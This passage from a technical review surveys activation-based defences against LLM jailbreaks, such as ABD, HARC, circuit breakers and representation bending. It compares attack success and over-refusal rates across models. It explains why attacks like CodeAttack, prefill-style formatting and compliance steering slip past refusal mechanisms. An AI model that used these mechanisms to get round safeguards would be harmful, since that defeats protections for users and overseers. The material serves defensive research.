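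| Attack | Vicuna 7B, no defence | Vicuna 7B, ABD | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The average with ABD was 98% for Llama 2 but only 69.5% for Vicuna. In a larger test with six attacks, ABD stopped 84.3% on average. It did best against GCG and other attacks that add a suffix, stopping 97.7% to 99.7% of them, but stopped only 20.8% of AutoDAN attacks. Gao and colleagues tuned ABD on a GCG suffix, so it may be partly specialised for suffixes. It still transferred to PAIR, stopping 91.5% of those attacks.

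These figures also depend on a crude measure. Gao and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the answer contains a phrase such as "I apologize", even if the model then complies.

ABD had little effect on the quality of answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o mini rated Vicuna's answers to 1,000 varied instructions from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.28 without ABD and 3.33 with it. This fits the claim that ABD reduces the model's ability by less than 2%, but a general test of quality gives little evidence about how ABD affects answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

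### Training a defence on simulated jailbreaks

A defence tuned on known attacks may fail on new ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Beyond the Support* by training the method from *AlphaSteer* on Mistral 7B. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful and specific they are. Without a defence, the average score under five attacks other than GCG was 59.0%. Training on GCG alone lowered it to 32.3%, and training on GCG and those five attacks lowered it to 5.4%. Some protection transferred from GCG to the other attacks, but much of it required training on those attacks too.

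Chen and colleagues trained a defence without any jailbreak prompts. They started from activations on plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and searched for vectors that cause a large and consistent change at a later layer when added at an early one. The search also kept the vectors different from each other. Many of them worked like jailbreaks. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 148 out of 512 vectors got a harmful answer to a given request, although the average cosine similarity between the vectors was only 0.11. This suggests that activations can move from refusal to compliance in many different directions.

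The defence is a small network that assigns a number f(x) to each activation x, with higher values for refused requests. While the model runs, the defence shifts the activation in several small steps to increase f, much as Kirch and colleagues steered with their non-linear probes. Each step is the gradient of f multiplied by a fixed number η.

Training keeps the landscape nearly flat around harmless requests and makes it steep around simulated jailbreaks. The defence acts more strongly where the slope is steeper, so it needs no threshold. If η is 0.5 and the slope stays constant, ten steps move an activation by 0.1 on a slope of 0.02 and by 4.5 on a slope of 0.9.

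Training alternates between searching for simulated jailbreaks where the slope is still too gentle and steepening it there. Chen and colleagues tested the defence on six attacks that were not used in training. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions close to the boundary of what a model should refuse.

| Model | Harm score, no defence | Harm score, with defence | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal, with defence |
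|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 23.3% |

The low harm scores are good evidence of transfer, because every attack was held out. However, the defended models also refused between a sixth and a quarter of the harmless questions. The true over-refusal rate could be higher, because 500 questions from OR-Bench were also in the training data. In Llama, the harm score fell by about 11 points while over-refusal rose by about 9, so a general increase in refusals could explain much of the drop. That explanation is less convincing for Mistral, where the harm score fell by 54 points.

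Chen and colleagues also tried simulating jailbreaks using only vectors that make the model open its answer with an agreeable phrase. In Llama, these simulations overlapped less with the activations of real jailbreaks, and the resulting defence was weaker. Real jailbreaks therefore seem to change the activations in other ways besides pushing the model towards an agreeable opening.

### Training the model to produce different activations

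Training can build a defence into the model's parameters. Circuit breakers, as Chua and colleagues describe them, train a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones. For example, training might change an activation from (3, 4) to (4, −3), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original. A later layer that reads along the original direction now receives 0 instead of 5, so the model can't continue the harmful answer as before. The aim is to disrupt harmful answers, and the model may produce nonsense instead of a refusal.

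Representation bending trains the model to shift its activations along learned safety directions. This is similar to steering, except that the change is stored in the model's weights.

Chua and colleagues propose a third method, HARC, based on their finding that jailbreaks can suppress either harm recognition or refusal. If the two signals always rose together, an attack would have to suppress both. Training proceeds in five steps:

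1. Compute harmfulness and refusal directions for the prompt, and another pair for the answer.
2. Select layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most from each other, but each direction is similar in the prompt and the answer.
3. On harmful requests, train the model to raise its activations along both directions. On harmless requests, train it to keep both low.
4. Apply the same rule to the averaged activations at the start of the answer.
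5. Recompute the directions every 200 training steps, because training gradually changes what they should be.

Let h be the activation's cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and r its cosine similarity with the refusal direction just before the answer. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

harmful request: max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

harmless request: max(0, h) + max(0, r)

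where m is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose m is 0.5. A harmful request with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

Chua and colleagues call this a coupling loss, but nothing in the formula links h to r, so a model could satisfy it by raising each signal separately. They acknowledge that the coupling is indirect and offer other evidence for it. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the selected layers. DAN and PAIR prompts also moved close to plain harmful requests, so both signals were active on prompts that had previously suppressed one of them.

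### What the defences cost

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, testing each against PAIR, CodeAttack, DeepInception and a persuasive rewriting attack. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, another set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. The last column shows the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Method | Mean ASR | Over-refusal on XSTest | General ability |
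|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6.7% | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 66.6% |
| Representation bending | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |

Models defended with representation bending had a lower ASR than those defended with HARC, but they refused most harmless questions. Qwen2.5 7B refused all of them, so its ASR of 1.9% is almost no evidence of whether the defence reverses what a jailbreak does. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%, but its instruction-following score fell from 53.6% to 0.4%. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model is still useful after an intervention, including in the steering experiments that relied on it.

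HARC's result is more informative because over-refusal fell along with the ASR. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave a higher ASR and much more over-refusal, which Chua and colleagues attribute to its lacking the coupling loss. But ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's, and that may explain much of the difference in over-refusal.

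This comparison comes from the HARC paper itself, and other researchers' figures for the same methods can be very different. In this table, circuit breakers hardly affect over-refusal, but Chen and colleagues found that they raised it from 7.4% to 49.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 1.7% to 83.3% on Mistral 7B. The two studies used different models and questions, so both findings could be correct, but the small effect in the HARC paper may not hold elsewhere.

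The two groups also report different results for how well circuit breakers protect Qwen2.5 7B against PAIR. Chua and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell from 74.8% to 51.5%, while Chen and colleagues found that their harm score fell from 32.6% to 8.9%. The measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how each group trained or tested the defence also mattered.

The results for CAST, ABD, simulated jailbreaks and HARC all come from fixed sets of known attack methods. Attackers who adapt to a defence, or who have access to the model's weights, can undo some of these protections.

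### Why a code disguise is harder to stop

HARC's effectiveness varies widely between attacks, which its average does not show. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the ASR from 47.0% to 6.0% for PAIR, from 65.5% to 1.0% for persuasive rewriting and from 24.5% to 1.0% for DeepInception. CodeAttack's ASR fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%.

Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens a harm signal already present in the model's activations. CodeAttack prompts produce almost no activation along the harmfulness or refusal direction, so HARC has little signal to strengthen. After training, the activations for CodeAttack prompts still resembled those for harmless prompts.

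They add that the loss gives the model almost no training signal on such prompts, but this doesn't follow from the formula. The gradient of a cosine similarity c with respect to an activation x has length

√(1 − c²) / |x|

For a given length of x, this is greatest when c is 0, so a prompt with no harm signal would get the strongest push if it were in the training data. The problem is more likely that the training requests weren't disguised as code. The model learned to refuse in response to the signs of harm in those requests, and a code disguise removes most of those signs.

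If so, CodeAttack succeeds mainly because the model fails to recognise the harm, as mismatched generalization predicts. Two other results fit this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals raised CodeAttack's ASR to 45.5%, so training the model to refuse did not help with requests in this form. The attack also worked better on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because a larger model is better at reading disguised requests but no better at refusing them. HARC reduced the ASR on that model from 68.8% to 24.2%.

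Even so, the model could evidently learn to use some sign of harm in its activations that the two directions miss. Direct preference optimization lowered CodeAttack's ASR to 15.7% on the 8B model, and adding HARC lowered it to 6.0%. The combination refused 10.0% of the XSTest questions, slightly less than the original model, so refusing everything can't explain the improvement. On Qwen2.5 7B, the combination had a higher mean ASR than HARC alone (26.0% versus 13.3%) but a lower ASR on CodeAttack (19.0% versus 34.0%).

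### When steering for another purpose makes jailbreaks easier

Developers may also steer a model for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, for example to reduce needless refusals. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested how this affects safety across five steering methods and four models. They set up every method to preserve refusals of harmful requests, in most cases by including such refusals in the training examples.

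The steering usually achieved its purpose, and it changed the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests by only −10 to +5 percentage points. The weakness appeared only when Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of unsafe answers to these jailbreaks among the five methods.

| Model | Before steering | After steering |
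|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 64–75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 45–58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 16–23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | 50–56% |

Testing only plain harmful requests would have missed most of this damage. Goyal and Daumé suggest that a vector encouraging compliance with harmless requests also affects jailbreaks because the two kinds of prompt have similar activations. They show this overlap for Qwen in a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of the information in the activations.

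One of the five methods removes the part of the steering vector that lies along a refusal direction. Li and colleagues found that removing this part weakened a vector's effect on jailbreaks, but here the rest of the vector still raised the share of unsafe answers by 9 to 25 percentage points. It may act on other directions that control refusal, or it may weaken the refusal direction indirectly in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed with perpendicular directions.

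Steering that makes a model slightly more helpful can also make it comply with many more harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, steering Llama 3 8B towards compliance reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the ASR of plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. Steering Llama 2 7B to answer in a structured data format raised the same ASR from 0% to 11.5%.

The paper also tested attacks that revise their prompts in response to the steered model's answers. One such attack succeeded 77% of the time on Llama 2 without steering, 95% with compliance steering and 88.75% with format steering. PAIR's success rate rose from 10% to 20% with compliance steering, though this test used only 50 requests.

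Steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer, where refusals usually begin. This may be why a formatting vector weakens safety, since an answer that starts as structured data skips the usual opening of a refusal, as in a prefill attack.

Preliminary tests in the same paper suggest that computing the steering vector from both harmless and harmful prompts reduces the damage. But most of Goyal and Daumé's methods already used examples of harmful requests with refusals, and jailbreaks still became more successful.
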